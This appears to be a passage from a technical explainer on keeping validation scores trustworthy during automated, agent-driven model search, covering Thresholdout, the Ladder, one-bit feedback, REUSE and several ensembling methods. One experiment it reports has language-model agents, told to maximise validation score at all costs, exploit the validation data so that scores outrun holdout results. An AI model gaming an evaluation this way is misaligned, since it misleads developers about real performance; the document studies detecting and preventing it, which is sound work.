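AIRA2's workers still received an exact score for every candidate. The vote of random guessers showed how much spurious accuracy a search can build from exact scores, and several methods reduce the risk by returning less information. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed one of them, Thresholdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. It answers each question about a model's accuracy as follows:

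1. Calculate the accuracy on the training set and on a hidden held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points with a little random noise added, return the training accuracy.
3. Otherwise, return the held-out accuracy with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

An answer of the first kind reveals only that the two accuracies are close. Because of the noise, no single held-out example has much influence on the answers, a property called differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues prove that models built from such answers will perform about as well on new data as on the held-out set. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out examples, provided that few of them reveal a large difference between the two accuracies.

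In the variable-selection experiment mentioned earlier, the training set and the held-out set each contain 10,000 examples. Each example has 10,000 variables of random noise and a label chosen by coin toss. An analyst keeps the variables whose correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and is at least one standard deviation from zero in both. The analyst then builds a classifier from the 500 of these with the strongest training correlations, counting each variable for or against a label according to the sign of its correlation. The classifier's accuracy is over 63 percent on both sets but 50 percent on new data.

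The arithmetic is the same as for the random guessers. A noise variable passes the filter with probability 2 × 0.159² ≈ 0.05, so about 500 pass. Their held-out correlations average 1.53 standard deviations, or 0.0153. On a held-out example, the sum of 500 such variables has a mean of 500 × 0.0153 ≈ 7.6 in the direction of the correct label and a standard deviation of √500 ≈ 22.4. The mean is 0.34 standard deviations from zero, so the classifier is right about 63 percent of the time.

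When the analyst could consult the held-out set only through Thresholdout, the classifier showed essentially no overfitting to it. The analyst could also still find real patterns. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables were weakly related to the label, so that a classifier using only those 20 would be right about 61 percent of the time, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

The formal guarantee requires far more data than the experiment used. The theorem requires about 1.7 million held-out examples for each unit of budget to keep 1,000 answers within 10 points of the truth with 95 percent probability. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in the experiment and do not intend the theorem's values to be used directly.

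The budget is a more practical difficulty. A neural network can reach 100 percent accuracy on its training data and 90 percent on new data and still be the best model available, but every question about it would use a unit of budget. The theorem does not require the first estimate to come from the training set, so a developer could let the agent use an ordinary validation set freely and have Thresholdout compare those scores with the scores on a protected set.

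### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. It stores the best loss released so far, R, and a step size η. If a new model's loss on the hidden examples is below R − η, the Ladder releases that loss, rounded to a multiple of η, and stores it as the new R. For any other model it returns the old R, so a participant can't tell whether a rejected model was slightly better than the leader, slightly worse or much worse. The Ladder adds no noise and doesn't use training scores.

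The Ladder estimates only the lowest true loss among the models so far, which is much easier than estimating every model's loss. A loss between 0 and 1 can fall by η at most about 1/η times, and all the other answers repeat the previous one, so there are relatively few possible sequences of answers. Blum and Hardt prove that after k submissions scored on n examples, the error is at most of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). With exact scores, the error can grow in proportion to √k.

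In practice the guarantee is weak. With 1,000 submissions and 10,000 examples, even the best step size only guarantees an error below about 16 points at 95 percent confidence. The method did much better than this when Blum and Hardt attacked it with the vote of random guessers, showing only a small bias. They used a version that needs no step size and releases a score only when the improvement is statistically significant. On real submissions to a Kaggle competition, this version produced almost the same leaderboard as Kaggle's own. Because that competition had little overfitting to begin with, the result shows only that the Ladder did no harm.

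Parallel agents can weaken the protection if each has its own Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when a participant has M accounts, the leaderboard needs about M/ε³ examples to keep the error below ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a fixed number of examples, eight separate Ladders would therefore have twice the error bound of one. Workers in a system like AIRA2 should share one running best score.

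### One bit for each model

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reduces the feedback further by telling the agent only whether each new model has beaten the best one so far. Before the search, the developer sets the number of models the agent may submit, T, and the number of improvements after which the search must stop, K.

We can derive a bound on the error by counting the possible sequences of answers. Fix the training data and every random choice the agent will make. Its next model then depends only on the answers it has received, so each sequence of answers leads to one particular model, which we could in principle work out without looking at the validation set. The first model always counts as an improvement. The model that makes the jth improvement is therefore determined by the positions of the other j − 1 improvements among the remaining T −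 1 submissions, and the number of possibilities is

Nⱼ = (T − 1 choose j − 1).

The earlier guarantee for classifiers fixed in advance therefore applies with M = Nⱼ. If we allow a failure probability δⱼ for the jth improvement and solve for ε, we get

εⱼ = √(ln(2Nⱼ/δⱼ)/(2n)).

Bertran and colleagues use 5,000 validation examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. The table divides a total failure probability of 5 percent equally among the seven.

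| Improvement | Possible models | Maximum error in the score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 |
| 6th | 1,906,884 | 4.5 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

Allowing for fourteen million possible models only doubles the margin for a single model, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of models. For 50 models fixed in advance, the same method gives a margin of 2.8 points. If the agent received one-bit answers with no limit on improvements, the margin would be 6.1 points. If it saw exact scores, each answer could take 5,001 values and the margin would be about 20 points.

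For accurate classifiers, a sharper inequality roughly halves the margins. In the experiments on five classification tasks, the margins were 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the actual differences between validation accuracy and accuracy on a separate holdout set were 0.0 to 1.9 points. The bound assumes that the agent learns about the validation examples only through these answers. A language model that had memorised some of the examples during training would break that assumption. The method also doesn't prevent overtuning, because a new model replaces the current best even if it gets only one more validation example right.

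Bertran and colleagues gave Claude Opus agents eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and predicting income from census data. On all eight, agents with one-bit feedback did as well on the holdout set as agents that saw exact scores, or slightly better. Each comparison used three runs per condition and at least 5,000 validation examples. One bit was likely enough because the agents were mostly choosing between approaches that differed greatly in quality.

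### What fits into a short prompt

Bertran and colleagues also tested how much information about the validation set ends up in a successful model. One agent searched with exact scores, and a second summarised the first agent's best strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent then had to build the model from this summary and the training data, without access to validation scores. If a gain depended on peculiarities of thousands of validation examples, the third agent should be unable to reproduce it from such a short summary.

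With either length of summary, the third agent came within 5 percent of the original validation result, or beat it, for 38 of 41 models. All the failures were on the image-recognition tasks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With no summary, the agent did only about as well as the first model of the original search, so the summaries carried useful information.

A margin of 5 percent is too wide to rule out the usual upward bias from choosing the model with the best validation score. On CIFAR-10, where the agents reached about 94 percent accuracy on 5,000 examples, the standard error is 0.34 points. Choosing the best of several hundred equally good models would inflate its score by only about 1 point, while the criterion allows a difference of 4.7 points. The closeness of validation and holdout results throughout the searches is better evidence. The formal bound for short prompts is also loose. With a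 vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token summary and 5,000 examples, it allows an error of about 20 points, and it applies to the third agent's model, not the original one.

In a further test, the researchers encouraged overfitting by letting agents see the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score at all costs. On some tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The agents exploited the validation data, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the holdout result. None of these 38 results could be reproduced to within 5 percent from a 128-token summary, and neither could six of the other 64.

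This makes the summary a useful check for gross exploitation, though it raises some false alarms and is less useful in subtle cases. An agent that rebuilds only the part of a strategy that doesn't exploit the validation set will roughly match the original's performance on new data, so a gap above 10 percent will almost always show up as a shortfall above 5 percent. A gap of 1 or 2 percent would go unnoticed.

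### Feedback on several criteria

The Ladder works because a single best score can improve only a limited number of times. With several criteria, many more models can be the best under some weighting of them. Suppose three successive models have error rates of 10 and 90 percent, 40 and 40 percent, and 90 and 10 percent on two tasks. The second model beats the first if both tasks count equally, and the third beats both if only the second task counts. Each new model therefore gets an informative answer under some weighting.

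Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, work out how much data this requires in the worst case. If users may weight the criteria as they like, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a limit. For any fixed number of criteria, the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of ln k, the number of examples grows with √k, as it does for answering arbitrary adaptive questions. This remains true even if the benchmark names only the winner. Comparing models on one criterion at a time requires far fewer examples, because the number of possible changes of leader then grows only in proportion to the number of criteria.

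Allouah and Duchi tested whether this matters in practice by attacking four real benchmarks that score language models on several tasks. They created thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, submitted the rules, and combined those with good released results by majority vote. In one version of the experiment, an average score was released only if it set a new record. In the other, a submission's scores on every task were released unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on all of them. The combined rule ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49 percent of trials when only record averages were released, and in 95 percent when scores for every task were released.

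Releasing only records is not safe without a minimum margin, as the 49 percent shows. On one benchmark, requiring an improvement of more than half a point reduced the rate of false winners from 56 to 8 percent with record-only feedback, but only from 93 to 67 percent with task scores. These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in normal development. A developer who wants the protection of one-bit feedback should still fix the weights before the search and withhold the separate task scores on the protected examples.

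### An error budget for every replacement

One-bit feedback limits how misleading the leader's score can be. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead aim to guarantee that every time a self-improving agent replaces its current system, the new one is truly better. In each round of their procedure, REUSE, the agent proposes K candidates. REUSE compares them with the current system on the same hidden examples and reveals to the agent only which candidate, if any, becomes the new system.

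The comparison uses only the M examples that exactly one of the two systems gets right. If the candidate is no better than the other system, the number it gets right should behave like the number of heads in M tosses of a fair coin, or be lower. REUSE accepts the candidate only if the probability of getting at least as many heads as the candidate's number of correct answers is below a strict limit.

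The limit comes from counting histories, as in the one-bit bound. Before round t, the agent can have made p replacements in (t − 1 choose p) × K^p ways, and each history leads to K new comparisons. REUSE assigns each of these comparisons an error allowance of

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × (t − 1 choose p) × K^(p+1)],

where α is the total allowed probability of any false replacement. Summed over all rounds and histories, the allowances come to no more than α. Part of each allowance goes to the coin-toss test, and the rest pays for a lower bound on the size of the improvement.

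The limit tightens quickly. With α = 5 percent, K = 8 and half of each allowance for the test, a candidate that disagrees with the current system on 100 examples must win at least 67 of them in the first round. In round 100, after three replacements, it must win at least 89. On a set of 2,000 examples, these thresholds correspond to measured improvements of 1.7 and 3.9 percentage points, so late in a search REUSE will reject many candidates that really are better.

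Sun and colleagues tested the procedure by having a small Qwen language model modify a forest-type classifier for 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round. They judged each replacement on 50,000 separate examples. The table compares REUSE with three simpler rules over 30 runs.

| Rule | Examples | True gain (points) | Replacements per run | False replacements, all runs | Excess of measured over true gain (points) |
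|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest score | 2,000 | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 0.43 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 2,000 | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Divide 5% equally among all tests | 2,000 | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 2,000 | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Take the highest score | 10,000 | 7.19 | 14.2 | 71 | 0.15 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 10,000 | 7.23 | 8.1 | 3 | 0.10 |
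| Divide 5% equally among all tests | 10,000 | 6.90 | 6.5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| REUSE | 10,000 | 7.19 | 5.9 | 0 | 0.06 |

REUSE made no false replacements, but its final models were no better than those of the rule that took the highest score. About a fifth of that rule's replacements were false when it had 2,000 examples. Most of them must have done little damage, or later improvements must have made up for it. Some may not have been false, since even 50,000 examples can't reliably determine the sign of a difference of less than about 0.1 points.

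Dividing the error budget equally also prevented false replacements, even though that rule doesn't account for adaptive search, so the experiment doesn't show that counting histories was necessary. REUSE's advantage with 2,000 examples was that it accepted more real improvement. It gives a quarter of its error budget to the first round, which favours large early gains. But its limit soon becomes stricter than the equal division's, so this may not explain the whole difference.

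The guarantee covers a single score and, like the one-bit bound, depends on the examples being independent and on the agent learning nothing from the validation set except the decisions. If a developer looks at the hidden scores and adjusts the agent's instructions in response, the agent gains information that the count of histories does not include.

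## Averaging the leading candidates instead of picking one

Thresholdout, the Ladder and REUSE make the leader's score easier to trust, but each search still ends with a single model. If ten candidates have almost the same validation score, a developer can instead keep all ten. The simplest way to do this has three steps:

1. Rank the candidates by validation score.
2. Keep the best K, with K fixed beforehand.
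3. For each new example, average the K models' predicted probabilities with equal weights, and choose the class with the highest average.

In the earlier normal model, with 100 candidates, 1,000 examples and a standard deviation of 1 point in true accuracy, the winner is expected to be 1.8 points better than the average candidate, but its true accuracy typically differs from the estimate based on its score by about 0.7 points. The top ten are expected to be only 1.3 points better on average, but their average accuracy is uncertain by about 0.2 points, because some of the ten are better than estimated and others are worse.

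The average member is thus about half a point weaker than the winner, and the ensemble is worthwhile only if combining the models gains more than that. The difference shrinks to 0.2 points if the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies is 0.5 points, and grows to 1.4 points if it is 2 points. The gain needed from averaging is therefore smallest when the candidates are so close that picking one is mostly a matter of luck.

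### When the average beats its best member

For squared error, the gain from averaging has an exact formula. Let q₁, …, q_K be the models' predictions for one example, q̄ their average and y the correct answer. Then

(qᵢ − y)² = (qᵢ − q̄)² + 2(qᵢ − q̄)(q̄ − y) + (q̄ − y)².

Now average both sides over the K models. The middle term disappears, because the deviations from an average sum to zero. Rearranging gives

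(q̄ − y)² = average of (qᵢ − y)² − average of (qᵢ − q̄)².

An ensemble's error equals the average error of its members minus their disagreement. *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994) bases its method for combining neural networks on this result. The result also applies to predicted probabilities scored by squared error, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

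Disagreement can't be negative, so the ensemble's error is never higher than its members' average error. The ensemble beats its best member only if the disagreement exceeds the difference between that average and the best member's error.

Suppose three models share an error with a mean square of 3, and each also has an individual error unrelated to the others. If the individual errors have mean squares of 1, 1.4 and 1.8, the models' total errors are 4, 4.4 and 4.8. Averaging leaves the shared error unchanged but reduces the individual part to (1 + 1.4 + 1.8)/9 ≈ 0.47. In the second row of the table, a much weaker model with an individual error of 9 replaces the third.

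| Ensemble | Errors of the three members | Average member error | Disagreement | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three similar models | 4.0, 4.4, 4.8 | 4.4 | 0.93 | 3.47 |
| One weak model | 4.0, 4.4, 12.0 | 6.8 | 2.53 | 4.27 |

The first ensemble beats the best single model, which has an error of 4, but the second does not, even though its members disagree far more. Dropping the weak model and averaging the other two would give an error of 3.6. Krogh and Vedelsby also derive the best unequal weights and show that the best weight for a poor or redundant member may be zero. In this example, the weak model should get about 6 percent of the weight instead of a third.

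The disagreement term doesn't contain y, so a developer can measure it on unlabelled examples without using up validation data. Choosing models that disagree as much as possible can backfire, as the second ensemble shows. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that developers should balance disagreement against the members' own errors.

The candidates with the best individual scores are not necessarily the best ensemble members. In *Learning with ensembles*, Sollich and Krogh solve a simple model of linear learners and find that a large ensemble does better when its members overfit their training data. Overfitting makes each member's predictions vary more, but averaging removes much of that variation.

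The formula holds only for squared error and an ordinary average. Wood and colleagues derive similar formulas for other losses, but each needs its own way of combining the predictions. Log loss needs the geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. The ordinary average gives a weaker guarantee, that the ensemble's log loss is at most the average of its members' log losses, because the negative logarithm is convex. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (Audhkhasi, Sethy and colleagues, 2013) gives an approximate version of the formula for any twice-differentiable loss.

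Majority votes scored by accuracy have no such protection. Suppose that three classifiers are all right on 40 percent of examples, and that on the other 60 percent exactly one is right, with each classifier being the right one equally often. Each classifier is right 60 percent of the time, but the majority vote is right only 40 percent of the time. Whether disagreement helps a vote depends on which examples the classifiers disagree about.

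### What theory guarantees

Statisticians have studied how much extra error is unavoidable when a developer doesn't know which candidate is best. In a problem they call aggregation, the developer has M fixed candidates and uses n fresh examples to build a predictor whose true error is close to that of the best candidate. The excess error is the predictor's true error minus the best candidate's.

Juditsky, Rigollet and Tsybakov prove in *Learning by mirror averaging* (2008) that, for squared loss, any rule that picks one of M candidates using n examples has a worst-case excess error of at least order √((log M)/n). Picking the candidate with the lowest validation error achieves this rate, so no other way of picking one can improve on it. *Optimal exponential bounds for aggregation of density estimators* (2014) extends both results to the estimation of probability densities. Suitable mixtures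 of the candidates have a much smaller excess error, of order (log M)/n. With 100 candidates and 1,000 examples, the two expressions are 0.068 and 0.0046, ignoring constants.

The worst case behind the first result shows why mixing helps. All the candidates are far from the truth in unrelated directions, and one is closer by an amount too small to detect reliably. A rule that picks one candidate will often miss the best, and even the best is poor. Averaging the candidates cancels their large errors. With M = 100 candidates, n = 1,000 and a noise level of 1, half the squared distance from the truth is 0.47 for the best candidate and 0.005 for the plain average.

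Lecué and Mendelson explain why the faster rate is possible in general in *Aggregation via empirical risk minimization* (2009). If two of the best candidates make very different predictions, averaging them reduces the squared error by a quarter of their mean squared difference. If the best candidates make similar predictions, most of the noise in their scores is shared and cancels when the developer compares them.

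Juditsky and colleagues' method, mirror averaging, starts with equal weights and goes through the validation examples one at a time. After each example, it makes every candidate's weight proportional to exp(−L/β), where L is that candidate's total loss so far and β is a constant that controls how quickly the weights shift towards the candidates with the lowest loss. The final weights are the average of the weights at every step, so the early, more even weights still count.

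For regression with normally distributed noise of variance σ², β = 2σ² + 2L² is large enough if every candidate's predictions are within L of the true function. The expected excess error is then at most β(ln M)/n. With σ = L = 1, M = 100 candidates and n = 1,000 examples, this bound is 0.018.

This guarantee does not cover the equal-weight average of the top K. Suppose one candidate is exactly right and the next nine each predict 1 too high. The equal-weight average of the ten is 0.9 too high, and its squared error stays at 0.81 however large the validation set is. Mirror averaging would gradually shift the weight to the correct candidate.

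Lecué and Mendelson show that averaging candidates can still leave an excess error of order 1/√n if the weights are chosen to minimise validation error, even with only about √n candidates. They reach the faster rate by using half the data to discard candidates clearly worse than the leader and the other half to fit weights for the rest.

The faster rate also depends on the loss function. *Optimal learning with Q-aggregation* (Lecué and Rigollet, 2014) proves it for losses that are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount, and that change at a limited rate. The proof also requires bounded predictions and answers. With a linear loss, a mixture's loss is the weighted average of its members' losses, so mixing has no advantage and the rate is √((log M)/n) again. Accuracy isn't convex, so these results don't cover how often a vote will be right. Like the simple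 bounds on inflation, they assume a fixed list of candidates, not an adaptive search.

### Ten models instead of one on small medical datasets

Top-K averaging is worth trying in medical studies with few patients, because their validation scores are noisy. *OmicsGBench* (Cornelis, Mathe and colleagues, 2026) used it when testing whether graph neural networks, which use known or estimated links between genes or proteins, predict better than simpler models. The six datasets each had 464 to 711 people and thousands of gene or protein measurements.

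They divided each dataset into five parts and rotated them, using three for training, one for validation and one for testing. Each validation set therefore had only about 90 to 140 people. For each type of neural network, they ranked the configurations by average validation score over the five rotations and averaged the predicted probabilities of the top ten. The score was macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and counts all classes equally.

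Averaging improved the mean test score of most graph networks, and of the ordinary neural network on all six datasets. The largest gains came where the single chosen model had scored badly. Most gains were smaller than the variation between rotations, which was usually 0.03 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That comparison is a poor test of whether averaging helped. A paired comparison within each rotation would be more informative, because the winner and the ensemble are tested on the same people. An improvement on all six datasets is unlikely to be chance alone, although the ordinary network was only one of nine types tested.

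Each person is in the test set in one rotation and in the validation set in another, so a ranking based on all five rotations has already used the test labels. The test scores of both the winners and the ensembles may therefore be slightly too high.

Averaging also changed which type of model scored best on some datasets. Graph networks had the best score on three datasets when each type was represented by its single winner, and on five when each was represented by the average of its top ten. Cornelis and colleagues don't conclude that graph networks are better, because the margins over the best simpler model were at most 0.03 and they had not built ensembles of the linear models. A fair comparison would average the top candidates of every type.

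### Repeating the selection

A top-K average still depends on one ranking from one split of the data into training and validation sets. For unstable methods, where small changes to the data often change the winner, *Balancing Between Bagging and Bumping* recommends repeating the whole selection with different splits, perhaps from different starting points, and combining the winning networks.

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, is the best-known version. Each round draws n examples at random from the n available, with replacement. On average, about 63 percent of the examples are drawn at least once, and the developer can use the remaining 37 percent for validation. The developer selects the best-performing model in each round, and the final predictor averages the selected models' predictions.

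Averaging the winners of repeated selection rounds makes the choice between configurations gradual instead of abrupt. If configuration A wins 60 percent of the rounds and B wins the rest, A gets about 60 percent of the weight in the average. A few different patients in the data might change that to 55 percent, whereas with a single split they could switch the choice from A to B. If A wins nearly every round, the selection was already stable, and repeating it will mainly smooth out the differences between training samples.

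The main drawback of repeating the search is the amount of training it requires. Twenty searches over 100 configurations take 2,000 training runs, while a top-K average reuses models from a single search. Cross-validation is a compromise that requires less training, because it already trains each configuration on several overlapping parts of the data. The developer can average the winning configuration's fold models instead of retraining it on all the examples.

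Krogh and Vedelsby tested a similar idea with five networks and 200 examples, holding out a different set of 40 examples for each network. The ensemble's error was about the same as when every network trained on all 200, because the other networks could learn from the examples that one network missed. Holding out data also provided an error estimate for each network. In other experiments, the error sometimes rose and sometimes fell, depending on the setup.

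### Averaging parameters instead of predictions

An ensemble of K networks must run all K for every prediction. Weight averaging avoids this by averaging the networks' parameters, number by number, to make one network of the original size. For a linear model, this gives exactly the same predictions as averaging the outputs. For networks with parameters θ₁, …, θ_K that lie close to their average θ̄,

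f(x; θ̄) ≈ average of f(x; θᵢ),

because small changes in the parameters have a nearly linear effect on the output, and the deviations from θ̄ cancel. The approximation gets worse as the networks move apart.

It can fail completely even for networks that compute the same function. Take a network with two hidden units, where relu(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise:

f(x) = a · relu(ux) + b · relu(vx).

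With u = 1, v = −1, a = 1 and b = −1, the output is always x. Swapping the two units gives u = −1, v = 1, a = −1 and b = 1, and the output is still x. But averaging the two sets of parameters makes all four zero, so the new network outputs 0 for every input. Networks trained from different random starting points can differ in the order of their units, as well as in what they have learned.

Networks from the same training run are more likely to be compatible. In 2018, Izmailov and colleagues proposed stochastic weight averaging, which averages parameters from several points late in one run. The parameters are then still moving around a region of low loss, and their average tends to lie nearer its centre. Averaging a preset range of checkpoints also removes the need to choose the one with the best validation score. If the network uses batch normalisation, which rescales its internal signals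 using stored averages, the developer must recalculate those averages afterwards.

Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can often have their parameters averaged too. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that such networks stay in one "basin" of the loss, a region where nearby parameters also work well. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues used this property to make "model soups" by averaging the parameters of networks fine-tuned with different settings. A uniform soup includes all the networks. A greedy soup starts with the best network on the validation set, tries adding the others from best to worst, and keeps each one only if the soup's validation accuracy does not fall.

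In the paper's main ImageNet experiment, the greedy soup was more accurate than the best single network, while the uniform soup was slightly less accurate, so not every network improved the average. The greedy method uses the validation set to decide whether to include each network, which gives it more opportunities to overfit.

In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), Li and colleagues applied weight averaging to much larger models. They averaged checkpoints from the pretraining of language models, the largest with more than 100 billion parameters. Averaging checkpoints trained at a constant learning rate improved performance and helped predict how well the model would perform after the learning rate was lowered. GeNeX (2026) also averages weights as one step in building an ensemble.

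Networks similar enough for weight averaging may gain less from being combined. Mustafa and colleagues compared ensembles of fine-tuned image classifiers on 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each, averaging the networks' outputs rather than their weights. Ensembles fine-tuned from a single pretrained network reached 73.7 to 75.6 percent accuracy, depending on what the researchers varied. An ensemble drawn from 15 networks pretrained with different random seeds reached 76.5 percent, though averaging the weights of those 15 would probably have failed.

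### What an ensemble costs to run, and how to choose K

The table compares the methods for K networks of equal size.

| Method | Networks run per prediction | Requirement | Use of validation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single winner | 1 | None | Picks one |
| Top-K average | K | Comparable outputs | Picks K |
| Checkpoint average | 1 | One training run | None if the range is preset |
| Uniform soup of the top K | 1 | Compatible networks | Picks K |
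| Greedy soup | 1 | Compatible networks | One decision per network tried |

The K networks in a top-K average can run in parallel, so with enough hardware the ensemble needn't be slower than one network. A single larger model is another option for a developer with more computation available. In Mustafa and colleagues' experiments, ensembles of 9 to 10 medium-sized networks on average reached 76.8 percent accuracy, compared with 76.2 percent for a single network with 40 times as many parameters as one member. The difference is within the margin of error, but the ensembles could match the large network with less than a sixth of the computation. Part of the benefit came from choosing different pretrained networks for each task, so other averages may compare less well.

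Trying every K from 1 to 50 and keeping the best would be another search on the validation set. Ensembles with similar K share most of their members, so the validation score would be inflated only slightly more, but the chosen K would partly reflect luck. It is better to set K in advance, based on how many models the developer can practically run. Cornelis and colleagues reported only K = 10.

Another option is to keep the candidates within a fixed margin of the best score, up to a maximum number. When choosing which pretrained networks to fine-tune, Mustafa and colleagues kept those within 2 percent of the best preliminary score, up to 15 networks. They call the 2 percent arbitrary. A margin based on the noise in the scores would be less so. For the developer with 1,000 examples and 5-fold cross-validation, whose configurations typically disagree on 10 percent of examples, the difference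 between two scores has a standard error of √(0.1/1,000) = 0.01, or 1 point.

Keeping every configuration within 1 point of the leader would then retain about five of the 100. Under the normal model, these five are on average 0.4 points less accurate than the winner is expected to be, so combining them must raise accuracy by at least 0.4 points to match the winner. If one configuration leads by several points, the rule keeps only that one, which keeps weak configurations out of the average.

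## Choosing and weighting ensemble members on validation data

An equal-weight average of the top K takes no account of how the models' mistakes fit together. Near-copies of the best model can fill most of the places, while a slightly weaker model that errs on different examples gets none. Greedy ensemble selection instead judges each model by what it adds to the ensemble. Caruana, Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, in *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models* (2004), introduced it for libraries of thousands of trained models. It works as follows:

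1. Start with an empty ensemble.
2. For each model in the library, calculate the validation loss the ensemble would have if that model joined it. Every pick counts equally in the average.
3. Add the model that gives the lowest loss. It stays in the library, so the method can pick it again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, such as 50.
5. Of all the ensembles built along the way, keep the one with the lowest validation loss.
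6. Give each model a weight equal to its number of picks divided by the total number of picks.

A model picked in 10 of 50 rounds gets a weight of 20 percent, and most models usually get no weight. The method uses only the models' stored predictions, so it requires no further training, and it works with any metric. With 50 models and 50 rounds, it compares 2,500 ensembles on the same validation examples.

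### A third member that fits noise

Suppose four regression models have the errors below (prediction minus correct answer). For simplicity, the validation set has only four examples, and four new examples represent the whole population.

| Model | Errors on validation examples | Mean square | Errors on new examples | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 0, −1 | 2.25 | 2, 2, 1, −1 | 2.50 |
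| B | 2, −1, 1, 2 | 2.50 | 2, −1, 1, 2 | 2.50 |
| C | 2, 2, 1, −2 | 3.25 | 2, 2, 1, −2 | 3.25 |
| D | −3, 1, 1, −2 | 3.75 | 3, 2, −1, 1 | 3.75 |

The ensemble's error on each example is the average of its members' errors, so four rounds of greedy selection go like this:

| Round | Model added | Ensemble | Validation error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| 2 | B | A, B | 1.19 | 1.38 |
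| 3 | D | A, B, D | 0.28 | 1.75 |
| 4 | B | A, B, B, D | 0.31 | 1.64 |

Adding B is a real improvement, because A and B partly cancel each other's errors on both sets. D is the weakest of the four, but on the first validation example its error of −3 by luck offsets the errors of A and B. On the first new example, all three err in the same direction. Adding D therefore cuts the validation error by three quarters but raises the true error by more than a quarter. D's individual score does not reveal this problem, since its mean square error is 3.75 on both sets.

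In step 5, the method keeps the ensemble from round 3, which gives each member a third of the weight. AutoGluon, a widely used program that trains and combines models automatically, follows this rule. Auto-sklearn, a similar program, skips step 5 and returns the last ensemble. In this example, Auto-sklearn's rule gives the better result because picking B a second time lowers D's weight.

### Safeguards against lucky additions

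Caruana and colleagues used three safeguards. One was to start from several of the best individual models instead of an empty ensemble, so that no early addition has a large weight. If greedy selection in the example starts from A, B and C, it still adds D next, but the true error rises only from 1.53 to 1.72.

Step 3 also helps by letting the method pick the same model more than once. Otherwise, the method would run out of good models and have to add weaker ones. In round 4 of the example, it would have to add C, and the true error would be 1.72 instead of 1.64.

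The third safeguard is to run the selection on many random subsets of the library and average the resulting ensembles. If each subset contains half the models, D is missing from about half the subsets, and any given lucky combination of five models is available in only about 3 percent of them.

Mustafa and colleagues looked for ways to reduce overfitting when building ensembles of fine-tuned image classifiers with 200 validation examples per task. All their ensembles lost more accuracy between validation and test than single models did. Caruana and colleagues had reported that allowing the same model to be picked more than once reduced overfitting, but Mustafa and colleagues found no such effect, and weighting the networks by how often they were picked did not improve performance either. They did not try averaging several ensembles, because they wanted to limit the number of networks in the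 final predictor, but they tried the related idea of drawing a new random sample of the validation examples in every round. This helped slightly when they selected networks by accuracy and not at all when they selected by log loss.

Switching the selection metric from accuracy to log loss helped most. Accuracy was too coarse on 200 examples, so the choice of which network to add depended on single examples, and several ensembles often tied. With log loss, test accuracy rose steadily as the ensemble grew, though selecting by accuracy worked better for very small ensembles.

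A larger library did not improve test accuracy. Choosing from 976 fine-tuned networks gave an average of 76.2 percent, while choosing from 60, after a quick preliminary ranking of the pretrained networks, gave 76.4 percent. The difference is too small to show that the larger library reduced accuracy, but the larger library required about 16 times as much fine-tuning.

### Stacking and leakage

Greedy selection gives each model one fixed weight. Stacking trains a second model, the combiner, which takes the first models' predictions as inputs and learns to predict the correct answer. The combiner may be a linear model, a set of decision trees or a neural network, so it can learn rules such as using one model's prediction only when another's is uncertain.

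The combiner must learn from predictions on examples that the members did not train on. Suppose model A has memorised its training data and is right on 100 percent of it but only 70 percent of new examples, while model B is right on 85 percent of the training data and 84 percent of new examples. A combiner trained on the members' training data would rely entirely on A. This is leakage, because A's predictions on that data contain memorised answers, which it won't have for new examples.

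*Regularized Neural Ensemblers* (Pineda Arango, Janowski and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of fitting ensemble members and combiners on the same data by merging the training and validation sets and using all of the data for both. On a collection of text classifiers, the test log loss of greedy ensembles was 0.69 times that of the best single model when the sets were kept separate and 0.75 times when they were merged, even though merging gave the members more training data. On a second collection, the combiners had a very low loss on the merged data but did only about as well on test data as an ensemble of randomly chosen models.

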